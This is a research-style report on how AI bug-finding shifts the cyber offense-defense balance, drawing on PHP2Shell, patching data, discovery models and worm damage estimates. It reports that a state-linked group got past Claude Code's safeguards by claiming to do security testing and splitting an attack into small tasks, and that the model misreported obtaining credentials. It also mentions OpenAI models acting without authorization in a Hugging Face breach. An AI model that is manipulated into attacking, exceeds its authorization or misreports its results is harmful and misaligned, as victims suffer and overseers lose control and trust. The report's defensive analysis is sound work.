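Attackers have exploited some of the flaws that AI has found. Hacktron, a defender's AI research agent, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let anyone run commands on the machine without logging in. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of its publication, and five more groups within seven. They stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency. Google describes such cases as an early indicator, not an established trend.

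The security firm VulnCheck keeps a broader catalog of exploited flaws. Mosk combined it with the US government's catalog to examine flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, attackers had exploited between 1.4% and 2.4% of them, depending on the group of firms. These rates are several times Google's 0.23%, but the flaws from 2024 had been public for up to 34 months, while Google's had been public for at most eight. Attackers will probably exploit some of the flaws that Google counted as unexploited. Infosecurity Magazine has also reported research that put the share of AI-discovered flaws exploited by attackers at 1%.

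### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used on the servers of roughly 70% of websites. When a PHP process runs out of memory, it jumps to its clean-up code. If it was building a piece of data at the time, the half-finished data stays in memory and the clean-up code treats it as complete. An attacker who can control the leftover bytes may be able to run any code on the server. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that PHP's maintainers knew of this weakness but had not thought it urgent and had debated how to fix it. They had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

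In August 2026 the security firm Calif found two flaws of this kind, later named PHP2Shell, while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI had paid for. Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, found them independently some weeks later with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). The maintainers already knew of the underlying weakness, so AI contributed at least partly by helping to show that attackers could use it.

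Calif and Wiz reported the flaws privately, but details were already spreading online by October 20, when Calif accidentally published a video demonstrating an exploit, according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline*. The PHP Foundation released the fix the next day, which was a day earlier than planned, according to the same article. The US National Security Agency told organizations to patch at once or take their servers offline.

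Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026) lists the Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments among those that took sites down. Dutch officials took the national digital identity service offline for a time, and French officials took down the Paris police website. They did so before attackers could reach the sites, so the outages resulted from the disclosure and don't count as successful attacks.

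Someone may have known about the flaws earlier. On October 17, Amazon recorded attempts to exploit them on its honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon couldn't say how the attacker had learned of the flaws. The information may have leaked, or someone else with a similar AI model may have found the same flaws.

Many servers stayed unpatched after the fix was released, a stage that Mosk's data leave out. Nearly a week after the fix, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 32.5 million PHP services on vulnerable versions and only 11.2 million on fixed ones. The number of vulnerable services may be lower, because Linux distributions often add a fix without changing the version number. Another 60 million services didn't show their version. About 4.3 million services upgraded on each of October 22 and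 23, and then the pace fell sharply. Two weeks after the fix, about 29 million of 46 million servers still looked vulnerable, according to the Japanese news site @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026).

Few of the millions of attempts to exploit the flaws are known to have succeeded, although the number of targets had made a mass compromise seem likely. The security firm Dream reported that Chinese hackers had breached 25 firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes how the hackers combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw that had been public since May, and gained lasting control of a machine in under 15 minutes. Palo Alto Networks, which makes the affected firewalls, withdrew its researchers' claim that someone had used PHP2Shell to breach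 a European government.

The security company Kaspersky reviewed the attacks on November 3 and found no large-scale compromise. An exploit that works everywhere is hard to write because it depends on how a server's copy of PHP was built, how much memory the server has and how the website handles requests. Of the about 19,000 devices in Kaspersky's account, attackers had picked out only 240 as targets. Stenberg's point about AI-found bugs seems to hold even for these flaws, which Wiz ranked among the most severe in software history. A skilled attacker could still use them against chosen targets, as the 25 breached machines show.

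After fixing PHP2Shell, administrators must update the same servers again for each later fix. On October 26 the developers released another update, for a flaw in a compression library that PHP uses. On November 23 Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a further flaw that could let attackers run code through interrupted changes to a user's session data.

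Whether the audit did more good than harm depends on who would have found the flaws next. Two teams found them within weeks of each other using commercial models, so an attacker could probably have soon done the same. But millions of owners did not patch and are now exposed to attackers who might never have found the flaws on their own.

### Attacks in which hackers used AI

AI helped find PHP2Shell, but the people who breached the 25 machines may not have used AI themselves. @IT does report that new exploits apparently made with AI appeared after the fix. The evidence that attackers used AI is clearer in a few other cases.

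In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, broke into a small number of them. The attackers told the model that they were doing legitimate security testing and divided the attack into small tasks. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the operation, though the model made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work. The group relied mostly on existing hacking tools, so the case is stronger evidence that AI can automate an attack than that it can find new flaws.

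In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a previously unknown flaw) in an attacker's hands that the company believed was developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a criminal group had written code to bypass two-factor authentication (the second check after a password) in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. The group planned to use it on a large scale, but its own errors probably got in the way. Google told the vendor, which released a patch.

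Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had an invented severity score and unusually neat, textbook formatting. Those clues are persuasive but easy to remove, and a more careful criminal would remove them. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on a private machine also leaves no records with an AI company. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers, and they give only a minimum for the total number of cases.

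The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that state-sponsored groups from China, North Korea and Russia have used AI for vulnerability research and other parts of their operations. Google also found malware that calls its Gemini model while running. In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's models acted without authorization, and no criminal or state directed them.

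### How much damage has there been?

None of these cases comes close to the roughly $10 billion that NotPetya cost. Neither Mosk nor Google measures losses, and Google counts a flaw that attackers used once the same as one they used against thousands of victims. The known harm from PHP2Shell is 25 breached machines, some days of lost public services and a lot of work for administrators. Nobody has reliably estimated the total cost.

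The benefits are even harder to estimate in dollars, because they consist mostly of attacks that didn't happen. In one small example from Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account, but this was fraud detection and didn't involve finding software flaws. Some of the harm may also be yet to come. The hackers who broke into the firewalls in October took passwords and private keys, which could let them back in after the owners have installed every patch.

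## Does finding more bugs favor attackers or defenders, and for how long?

Vendors can use bug-finding tools to fix flaws and attackers can use them to exploit flaws, so better tools could shift the offense-defense balance (the relative advantage of attackers or defenders) either way. The record of 2026 doesn't show which side gained, because Mosk's counts are consistent with either a moderate rise or a moderate fall in attacks. Simple models suggest that when both sides improve together, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. How long attackers keep gaining depends largely on how fast vulnerable machines receive fixes, and some never do.

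### A stock of 1,000 flaws

Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share x of them. Whether one side finds a flaw doesn't affect the other side's chance of finding it, and defenders immediately fix whatever they find. A flaw is useful to attackers only if they have found it and defenders haven't, which has a probability of x(1−x). On average, attackers can use 1,000·x(1−x) flaws.

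| Share each side finds | Flaws only attackers know | Flaws both sides know | Flaws nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 980 |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 640 |
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10 |
| 99% | 10 | 980 | 0.1 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a small share of a program's flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use almost everything they find. If both sides go from finding 1% of the flaws to 2%, the number attackers can use nearly doubles. Once both sides find more than 50%, further progress on both sides reduces that number, because defenders have already fixed most of the flaws that attackers find. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows how many flaws a large program has.

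The model behind this calculation comes from *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019). If there are N flaws, and attackers find A of them and defenders find D, attackers can expect to hold A·(N−D)/N zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar rise and fall in a model of ground invasions. Attackers can break through gaps in a thinly held border, and at first larger armies on both sides make the breakthroughs larger. The breakthroughs shrink once the defender has enough troops to hold every point.

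If defenders search more and attackers don't, the attackers' supply of flaws always falls, so the formula is no reason for defenders to stop looking for bugs. When attackers find 20% of the flaws, their supply drops from 160 to 80 as the share defenders find rises from 20% to 60%. The supply rises in the table only because both sides improve at once, as they might if a developer released a powerful model to everybody.

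An average can also hide how much damage one flaw could do. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 flaws are good enough for an elite exploit, the kind that could drive a large worm. When each side finds 20% of the flaws (x = 20%), the chance that attackers alone hold at least one of those 10 is 83%. At 90% it is still 61%, and it returns to its starting level of 9% only when both sides find 99%. Defenders trying to prevent a single elite exploit therefore have to search much more thoroughly than defenders trying to reduce ordinary break-ins.

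### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

In practice the two searches are unlikely to be independent, because some flaws are easier to find and both sides will tend to find those. Suppose each side has found 20% of the 1,000 flaws, but defenders have found 60% of the ones that attackers found. Attackers then hold 80 flaws that defenders haven't found (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.4), instead of the 160 they would hold if the searches were independent.

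Researchers have argued about the size of this overlap for more than twenty years. In his 2004 paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Eric Rescorla asked whether the effort of finding and patching flaws makes anyone safer. He assumed that the chance of two people finding the same bug was close to zero in most cases, because software has so many bugs and people have found so few of them. If he was right, a defender who fixes a flaw rarely takes one away from an attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart supports this view, and they call the study the most sophisticated analysis of rediscovery up to that time, though not conclusive.

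Cramer (2004), a security officer at Duke University, replied to Rescorla on a mailing list that discoveries come in clusters, because after people learn of a new type of flaw, attackers and defenders both look for it in other programs. His example was "off by one" errors, in which a program miscounts by one. He admitted that the theory worked less well for classic flaws that people have been looking for all along, such as buffer overflows (the missing length check in the file-sharing service is one).

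Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* estimates that the overlap between the bugs attackers and defenders find is 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products. Both figures come from a mathematical model of the zero-day market rather than direct measurement. HackerOne developed the model with researchers from MIT and Harvard. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* concludes that rewarding people for better discovery tools is a more efficient way to drain attackers' stockpiles, even though the company sells bug bounties.

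If the two searches were independent, a 0.8% overlap would mean defenders had found only 0.8% of the flaws. Mature software would then belong in the top row of the table, where progress on both sides helps attackers most.

These estimates predate today's AI models, which could raise the overlap. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that people using highly optimized tools might find the same flaws more often than people using their own ad hoc methods, which would favor defenders. Calif and Wiz found the PHP flaws of October 2026 within weeks of each other, both using GPT-5.6 Sol, which fits that idea. But Halstead and Righetti point out that people use different AI models and set them up differently, which could keep the overlap low. One case can't show how often two AI-assisted teams find the same flaw, and no good estimate exists yet.

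Overlap also requires both sides to examine the same code. In a 2017 column for the computing association USENIX, Geer suspected that more than half of the code a country depends on is unique to that country. If he is right, a government can keep quiet about many flaws in a rival's software at little risk to itself, leaving the rival's defenders to find them.

### Does the supply of flaws run down?

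The table also assumes a fixed stock of flaws, which defenders can use up if they search hard enough. Rescorla doubted that they were doing so, because he couldn't rule out from his data that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If the stock hardly shrinks, publishing flaws and patches does little to reduce attackers' supply of zero-days, while showing them how to attack anyone who hasn't patched.

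In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment found evidence that undiscovered flaws were running out in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its developers' attention to security. In 2006 he and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis with more data. The flaws still appeared to be running out, but the decline began later in the system's life and was slower than Ozment had first thought. Twenty years later, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, according to Halstead and Righetti. Human searchers may have been slowly using up the flaws that people can find, while missing others that AI can find.

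Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modeled this difference by writing the rate of discovery as C·t^(−α), where t is the number of weeks of searching, C is the initial rate, and α measures how quickly new flaws become harder to find. For simple fuzzers, α was between 2 and 4. With α = 3 and their estimate of C, a fuzzer would find about 43 flaws in total, however long it ran. For the people in a bug bounty program, α was only about 0.4. They would find about 100 flaws in the first year and 400 in the first ten, and under this formula the total would keep growing without limit.

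Lohn and Jackson concluded that a tool that quickly finds all the flaws it can is ideal for checking software before release. A more creative tool may never run out of flaws to find, so it could do net harm by continually exposing them in software that people already use. Today's models seem closer to the creative kind, judging by the OpenBSD flaw and the hundreds that Mythos Preview found in Firefox. But Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which suggests that heavy checking can still find nearly all the flaws in a small program.

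Defenders may never run out of flaws to find. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether flaws could be "dense" in the mathematical sense, meaning that there is always another one between any two, as with fractions. A real program has finite code, but a defender might not be able to tell a very large number of flaws from an infinite one.

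Programmers also keep adding flaws, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used applications. Attackers can also offer overworked maintainers a "fix" that contains a new flaw. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research in which such an attack cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated defenses caught only about 62% of attempts.

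Defenders have one large advantage with new code, which is that they usually see it first. Suppose a new version of the program adds 200 flaws. If both sides start searching after the release and gradually find 90%, attackers' own supply of these flaws climbs to 50 and then falls to 18. If defenders find 90% before the release, only 20 flaws are left, and attackers who find 90% of those also end up with 18. But they never have the 50. (This advantage is smaller for open-source projects, where attackers can read code as soon as the developers publish it.)

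### From finding a flaw to patching a machine

The table also counts every flaw defenders find as fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that one AI system in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. If attackers independently found 77% of the 1,000 flaws, 177 of the flaws they found would remain unfixed by a defender who fixed all 77% it found. If the defender fixed only 61%, 300 would remain. The gap between finding and fixing is often wider outside contests. By late May, for example, open-source maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

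Users then have to install the patch. Lohn and Jackson combined older data on how long people take to write patches, install them and write exploits. Vendors had a patch ready before disclosure in 78% of cases. In the other 22%, the share of machines open to attack rose to 41% after 55 days, as exploits appeared faster than users patched. It was still 8.5% after a year.

Faster exploit writing made a large difference, while faster patch writing made little because most of the delay was in installation. On the installation curve used, half of users install a patch within about 100 days. If the patch and the exploit are both ready on day 0, 81% of machines are still exposed after 30 days. If users install patches five times as fast, that falls to 35%.

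AI can now write some exploits almost immediately after a patch is released. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Mythos Preview wrote working demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch. Anthropic reported this result about its own model. Even if ordinary attackers take a few days, most of the delay that used to protect those who patch slowly is gone.

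The data on installation are incomplete. Halstead and Righetti collected most of the figures below, and the last row uses the PHP count from October and November 2026.

| Software | Share of users or machines patched | Time after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Various programs, 2008–2014 | 50% | 15–268 days |
| Various programs, 2008–2014 | 90% | 129–799 days |
| Windows 10, reported in 2020 | 90% | 1 week |
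| Windows, reported in 2021 | 80–90% | 1 month |
| Microsoft Exchange servers, 2021 | 80% | 10 days |
| Microsoft Exchange servers, 2021 | More than 92% | 23 days |
| PHP servers, 2026 | About 37% | 2 weeks |

Patching has probably become faster since 2014, at least for Microsoft's products. Halstead and Righetti think the Exchange figures may be better than average because attackers were already exploiting the flaws, so owners had a reason to hurry. Organizations running PHP had the same reason but appear to have patched much more slowly, though the count is incomplete. This suggests that patching could be slow for software that thousands of organizations must each update separately.

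Several mathematical models from 2026 treat the discovery and repair of flaws together. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a case in which AI makes flaws appear and attacks proceed four times as fast. The expected number of open flaws grows substantially if defenders don't speed up as well. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds the assumption that more attackers can gather around a flaw the longer it stays open. In that model, defenders who patch faster can still fall behind if they find flaws too slowly.

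*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) also accounts for the attacker's costs. Defenders find flaws at rate m and repair them at rate μ. A rational attacker stops searching when m·μ exceeds a threshold θ = vr/c, where v is what access is worth to the attacker, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c is the cost of searching. Below the threshold, the probability of a compromise is 1 − √(mμ/θ).

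If m·μ is a quarter of the threshold, for example, the attacker succeeds half the time. If the defender doubles both m and μ, m·μ reaches the threshold and the attacker gives up. But if a new AI system makes both sides' searches four times as productive, m and r rise together and the probability stays at 50%. In this model, equal gains in discovery cancel out, and faster repair still helps the defender. The result is of little use against a state that would spend almost anything to get access, since v is then enormous.

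### How long would attackers benefit?

Halstead and Righetti give the most specific answer, for worms that attack widely used software. They expect that releasing a model that is better at finding flaws and writing exploits would raise the risk in the short term, "within 2 weeks to 3 months," unless governments or companies speed up patching. Defenders would plausibly start to benefit after around 6 to 12 months.

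The shorter period is based on the paper's guess that users of widely used software install 90% of patches within two weeks to three months. The paper says it lacks good current data, and the PHP figures suggest that the upper end may be too low for some software. At the average pace of the first two weeks, 90% of PHP servers would have had the fix after about ten weeks, but patching had already slowed sharply after the first few days.

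The delay they estimate also begins with each patch. If a model keeps finding flaws for a year after its release, each new patch starts another delay, and the period of higher risk could last much longer than three months.

The figure of 6 to 12 months is based on release schedules. Apple and Google release a new operating system about once a year. Microsoft makes one major update to Windows a year and releases a new version about every three years. Developers can use AI to check each new version before anyone installs it, so the risk falls as people replace their old software. Defenders would begin to gain after 6 to 12 months, but the full benefit would take longer because many people put off replacing software for years. When WannaCry struck in 2017, about 400 million computers, a fifth of the world's total, ran Windows 8 or older. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users compromised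 by the worm.

Halstead and Righetti call the longer-term effect ambiguous because it depends on whether AI keeps finding flaws in released software, how much new software people write, and how many flaws developers remove before release. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the balance to favor defense decisively if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws and find them faster than new ones appear.

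New models could keep postponing the point at which defenders gain the advantage. AISI estimates that models' time horizon on hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months, while defenders may need 6 to 12 months to start benefiting. Defenders might find 99% of the flaws that one model can find, but the next model might be able to find another 1,000, of which defenders have found only 1%. Attackers would then regain the advantage for a while, even though the software had improved. This can't go on forever if the number of flaws is finite, but nobody knows how many times it would repeat.

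The case that finding more bugs favors defenders in the long run is most convincing for products such as browsers and phone operating systems, where one company writes the code, can check it before release and can install updates automatically. The case is weaker for open-source components that thousands of other products copy, because each of those products needs its own update.

### Does an advantage in bugs decide who wins?

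Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike and when, but they have to get through every layer of protection on networks that defenders design and can watch. Lohn lists 44 ways AI could change cyber conflict and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

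Some researchers expect an overall advantage for attackers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites several of them and argues that defenders can find flaws but struggle to predict which ones attackers will use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI security tools, so a hospital or power company may hesitate to adopt one that could break something. Attackers have less reason to hesitate because they can tolerate a tool that often fails.

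*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) used live contests between AI agents that attacked and defended computer systems to test whether attackers inevitably have an advantage. When a successful defense also had to keep the services running, the difference between attackers' and defenders' success was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against an inevitable advantage for attackers, though the test could have missed a small difference. The defenders in these contests could also fix their own machines immediately, whereas real defenders lose most of their time waiting for vendors to release patches and getting users to install them.

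### Organizations that patch late or never

In the stock model, finding more bugs favors defenders in the long run, but on a machine that never gets patches it favors attackers. Attackers can use any flaw they find themselves, and they can learn about the defenders' finds by studying the published patches. A defender who finds more bugs therefore makes an abandoned router easier to attack, even while protecting the owner of an updated phone. If each side independently finds 50% of 1,000 flaws, attackers can use 750 of them on the unpatched machine. If each finds 90%, attackers can use 990, compared with only 90 on a machine that gets every fix immediately.

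*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that much of the economy is made up of "trailing-edge organizations", firms with old software, few security staff and slow patching. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. A business without such a policy may still update automatically, so the other 68% were not necessarily slow. Predictions that defenders will eventually win assume that defenders invest in security as the threat grows, and Murphy and Stone doubt that trailing-edge organizations will do so in time.

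Many of these firms have been safe because skilled attackers are scarce and have had better targets. Suppose breaking into a small manufacturer takes $5,000 of a hacker's time and brings in $3,000 on average. A criminal who wants money won't bother. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack nets $2,500 on average, even though the manufacturer's software is no less secure.

Birger Toedtmann anticipated this in 2004, when he objected on a mailing list that Rescorla's (2004) analysis left out large-scale automated attacks. The analysis assumed that the few people who knew of a secret flaw would exploit it by hand, so the harm would stay small. That assumption was doubtful even then because worms already existed, and AI agents that can carry out a whole attack make it more doubtful.

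Murphy and Stone predicted that attacks would soon increase dramatically. Google's count of exploited n-days did rise in 2026, but it doesn't measure how many small firms attackers hit. The limited harm known from the PHP flaws suggests that attackers still lack either the skill or the motive to attack most of the vulnerable machines, even when there are millions. That protection could disappear quickly if reliable exploits become cheap.

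Better bug-finding alone won't help firms that don't install fixes. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* imagines a network in which AI agents find and patch flaws in all of an owner's software without waiting for the vendor, but notes that software licenses would have to change first. It also warns that attackers will concentrate on old software whose flaws defenders can find but can't reliably patch. Owners may have to disconnect or replace the machines running that software, which costs money up front. According to Murphy and Stone, firms tend to increase their security spending sharply only after an attacker has succeeded.

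## How much economic damage could an AI-enabled cyberattack do?

A worm can reach thousands of badly patched firms in a day with no further effort from the attacker, while breaking into them one at a time takes work, even with AI. Worms are therefore an obvious way for a cyberattack to do enormous economic damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits, worms would do about $1 billion to $10 billion more damage in an average year. The worst single worm might cost around $150 billion. These figures depend heavily on two attacks from 2017 and on the opinions of about 20 people.

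### Why worms?

Halstead and Righetti study only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. They leave out espionage, attacks on physical equipment and worms that merely clog networks with traffic. One reason is that a data-destroying worm seems to need only one very hard ingredient, the exploit, while sabotaging machinery needs several. Stuxnet, a worm the United States and Israel used to damage Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was part of an operation that involved human spies and mock centrifuges for testing and cost an estimated $1 billion to $2 billion.

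Another reason is that plenty of people seem willing to release a worm. Researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of major cyberattacks since 1998 includes 17 worms, and individuals probably wrote many of the early ones. ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in 2000 and corrupted documents, infected about 50 million computers. Its author apparently wanted to prove his skill, and by one estimate needed two person-weeks to write it.

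Worms then became much harder to write. Microsoft introduced better email filtering and regular patches in 2003, and a 2004 change to Windows XP's update settings raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. The list contains only two worms after 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, both launched by states. Halstead and Righetti infer that individuals lost the ability to launch big worms, though they probably still wanted to.

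### The 2017 leak

Both worms used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had it by 2012, and its analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code. EternalBlue needed no click or password, gave the attacker the highest privileges on the machine, and worked on about 400 million computers before Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on April 14.

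Security researchers found an early version of WannaCry in February, but it had no means of spreading. On May 12, North Korean hackers released a version that used EternalBlue, and it infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours. Before encrypting files, WannaCry checked whether a web page existed at a gibberish address and stopped if it did. A security researcher noticed this and registered the address, which halted most of the damage.

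Russian hackers released NotPetya on June 27 through an update to accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. Once inside a company's network, it spread with EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit. It also took passwords from the memory of infected machines, which let it reach patched computers. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but this was probably a disguise, because nobody could recover the files. It was built to spread within networks and not between them, but companies such as the shipping firm Maersk had connected their Ukrainian offices to their networks in the rest of the world.

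The February version of WannaCry is good evidence that the exploit was the bottleneck. North Korea had the ransomware but lacked the means to spread it until EternalBlue leaked two months later. Exploits also cost far more than ransomware. A ransomware payload like WannaCry's sells for about $1,000, while Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue cost between $180,000 and $910,000 in staff time, assuming one to five people worked on it for a year. Brokers now pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit.

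Russia may well have been able to write its own exploit. If so, it probably preferred to save its exploits for spying and use a leaked one for a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Either way, the best exploits were scarce even for states.

The leak is also some evidence against the bottleneck theory. Anyone could download EternalBlue in April 2017, and there were far more individual hackers than states, yet no individual launched anything comparable before most people had patched. WannaCry contained many errors even though a state's hackers wrote it. Building the rest of a worm must therefore take real skill. Halstead and Righetti's rough guesses for WannaCry range from 3 to 25 person-months.

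An AI model that can write elite exploits could probably also help with the other steps, which are largely programming. It might make elite exploits unnecessary by combining many weaker exploits in one worm or by writing a worm that changes its own code to evade defenses. The GovAI estimates don't cover those cases.

### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

The best evidence on NotPetya's damage comes from Crosignani and colleagues (2023), the only study Halstead and Righetti found that explains its method. The researchers added up the losses reported by eight firms outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion. They then compared these firms' customers with similar companies that had no link to a victim, and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total of $9.1 billion is about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

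This estimate could be too high, because some of the lost sales went to competitors or happened later. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, and Ukraine had about 75% of the infections. A cruder method, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives a worldwide total of $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti trust that method less and settle on roughly $10 billion.

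WannaCry's cost is harder to estimate. If each infected machine cost about $17,000, as with NotPetya, the total would be around $4 billion. That is probably too high, because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Scaling up from the costs to English hospitals gives about $1 billion, but that figure relies on several guesses.

### How bad could one worm be?

Both worms could easily have done more harm. NotPetya's creators could have let it spread between networks, as WannaCry did. WannaCry's creators could have left out the check that stopped it. And if either worm had exploited a zero-day, no machines would have been patched against it.

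WannaCry infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours before the worm's kill switch stopped it. Halstead and Righetti calculate the damage it would have done if infections had kept doubling at that rate and each had cost the same. Within four more hours, it would have infected 2 million machines and done $21 billion in damage. Within eight, it would have reached 24 million machines and $210 billion, and within 13, all 400 million vulnerable machines and $3.9 trillion.

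They don't believe the larger numbers, because a worm spreads more slowly once many of the machines it tries are already infected, and meanwhile people disconnect their computers and install patches. Damage also grows more slowly than infections do. A company that loses a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less.

Their other rough methods give very different answers. If a worm had cost the whole world the 0.5% of GDP that Ukraine's minister claimed, the loss would have been $408 billion. If it had destroyed 5% of the world's two billion computers, as a Ukrainian official said NotPetya did in Ukraine, replacing them at $500 each would have cost $50 billion. (Their report gives $25 billion, apparently a slip in the multiplication.)

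A more careful estimate comes from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which in 2019 published three scenarios for an imaginary ransomware worm called Bashe. An employee opens an infected email, and the worm encrypts computers across the company's network, then emails itself to everyone in the victims' address books. The scenarios differ mainly in how many operating systems the worm can attack, and in the most severe one it also deletes backups.

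| Bashe scenario | Devices with a targeted operating system | Companies infected | Computers encrypted | Direct loss | Indirect loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 43% | 250,000 | About 30 million | $59 billion | $26 billion | $85 billion |
| S2 | 97% | 501,000 | About 60 million | $110 billion | $49 billion | $159 billion |
| X1 (also deletes backups) | 97% | 613,000 | About 73 million | $133 billion | $60 billion | $193 billion |

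Most of the loss comes from interrupted business. In the mildest scenario, lost productivity and consumption account for $50 billion, cleanup for $8 billion and ransoms for $1 billion. The total is $2,600 to $2,800 per infected computer, compared with $17,000 for NotPetya. This supports the view that the cost per machine falls as a worm infects more machines.

Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion as a rough upper bound for the damage from a worm today, which is close to the middle Bashe scenario. Security has improved since 2017. Microsoft said that Windows 10 either blocked NotPetya or limited its effects, and modern security software can detect a machine that suddenly starts scanning a network. Matching EternalBlue's power would now usually require chaining three or four exploits.

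An attack could exceed this bound. Lloyd's assumed that a worm could infect at most about 40% of the computers inside a company, and usually 10 to 20%. But NotPetya infected 90% of one Ukrainian bank's computers and every Windows system in an American hospital network. The Bashe worm also depends on somebody opening an email, while a worm with an elite exploit doesn't. And an attacker could delay the encryption until the worm had spread widely, leaving defenders less time to react.

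A worm that caused $150 billion in losses would exceed California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk, if the losses counted as property damage. It would still fall slightly short of the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### From the cost of a worm to a yearly risk

Halstead and Righetti calculate yearly risk by estimating three things for each of the five levels of attacker. Capability is the chance that an attacker at that level could build a data-damaging worm within a year. They split this into writing the elite exploit and building the rest of the worm. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker at that level would release a worm that year if able to. Damage is the cost of the attack.

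The table shows their own median estimates without further progress in AI. The last column multiplies the other three.

| Level | Can write an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| OC2: individual professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| OC3: criminal or terrorist group | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
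| OC4: states such as North Korea | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| OC5: strongest states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

If pᵢ is the chance of an attack from level i, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅). Here that comes to 4.2% a year. With damage of $10 billion per attack, the expected loss is $420 million a year. (Halstead and Righetti's published results come from simulations that draw each number from a range, so they differ from this simple product.)

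Nearly all the people willing to launch a seriously damaging cyberattack are hobbyists and individual professionals, who account for almost none of the risk because they lack the ability. Most of those who have the ability don't want to attack. AI could raise the risk by making the willing people capable.

The survey respondents gave quite different numbers. The same multiplication gives a yearly chance of 38% with the median expert's answers and 26% with those of the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments). The historical rate is about 13% a year, based on two such worms that caused at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025. That rate is uncertain because both worms came from the same leak, and counting them as one event would halve it.

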